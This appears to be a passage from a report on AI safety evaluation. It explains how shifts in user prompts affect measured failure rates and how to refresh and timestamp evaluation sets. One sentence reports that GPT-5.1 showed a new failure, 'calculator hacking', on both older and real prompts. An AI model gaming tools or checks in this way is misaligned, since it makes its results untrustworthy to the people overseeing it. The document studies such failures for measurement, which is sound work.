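OpenAI made that comparison when it replayed two sets of conversations through GPT-5.4. The change of prompts altered the measured failure rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. This may seem to conflict with a 73% loss, but the studies measured different things:

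| | Seegmiller and Preum | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small models, each trained on different prompts | GPT-5.4 throughout |
| Age difference between prompts | Up to about a year | 6 to 15 weeks |
| Quantity | Share of comparisons lost to a rival | Ratio of two failure rates |

A model whose answers are always slightly worse than its rival's will lose every comparison, even if neither model ever gives a harmful answer. A harmful behaviour could rise from 1 to 10 in 100,000 replies and hardly change the share of comparisons lost. The two results can therefore both be right, and neither can be converted into the other.

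Although the factor of 2.5 was the worst of 20 categories, it is still larger than the change from 1.9 to 2.8 in the coding example. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons as reasons later prompts may differ. They add that privacy changes can alter which conversations a developer may use. The log would then change even if people kept sending the same prompts.

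WildChat provides a test of changes in use over two to three years, although its users also differ from ChatGPT's. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts made from its prompts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. GPT-5.1 showed a new failure, calculator hacking, at similar rates on WildChat prompts and in real use, even though people wrote those prompts before the model existed. But WildChat has too few agent tasks for reweighting to correct its large forecast errors on them, so a tester needs newer prompts for those tasks.

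### Refreshing an evaluation set

To estimate current failure rates, a tester needs a recent random sample of prompts from all users. Following the same people for years would miss the newcomers who seem to have changed Copilot's traffic. The sample also needs existing users because their use can change over time, as it did on ChatGPT.

An evaluation set containing only new prompts can't show whether the model has improved. Suppose last year's model gave acceptable answers to 90% of last year's prompts, and this year's model does so for 88% of this year's. The model may have become worse, or the prompts may have become harder. If this year's model scores 93% on last year's prompts, it has improved on those, and this year's prompts are harder for it.

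Keeping part of the set fixed is therefore worthwhile. Using the same prompts also makes comparisons more precise. If two models each succeed on about 90% of 500 separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 percentage points. If they answer the same 500 prompts and their results differ on 6% of them, the standard error is about 1.1 points. The tester should also keep the old answers, so that a new grader can mark both models' work.

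The fixed part of an evaluation set becomes less representative of current use over time. Developers may also correct the particular failures it exposes, or its prompts may get into training data. The tester should report the score on the fixed part separately and leave it out of the estimate for current traffic.

Each prompt also needs a timestamp. *It's About Time* (2025) found that Copilot users asked more about programming on weekdays, gaming at weekends and philosophy late at night, while conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day. A set drawn on a Saturday would differ from a replacement drawn on a Tuesday even if use hadn't changed from one month to the next. Testers can avoid this by sampling whole weeks and comparing the same season in different years. Recent prompts are probably best for forecasting the next few weeks, but an estimate for a whole year needs prompts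 from throughout the year.

Between refreshes, a team can check with little effort whether the set is out of date by labelling a random sample of recent prompts each month. If the rate within each topic stays the same, a change in topic shares can move the overall rate by at most the total variation distance between the old and new shares, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest topic rates. In the coding example, this limit is 0.1 × (10 − 1), or 0.9 per 100,000, which equals the rise from 1.9 to 2.8.

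This limit doesn't cover changes within topics or new kinds of use. The tester has to grade some fresh prompts from each large topic to detect changes within it. Someone also has to read the recent prompts that match no existing topic, and add a topic when several of them ask for the same kind of thing.
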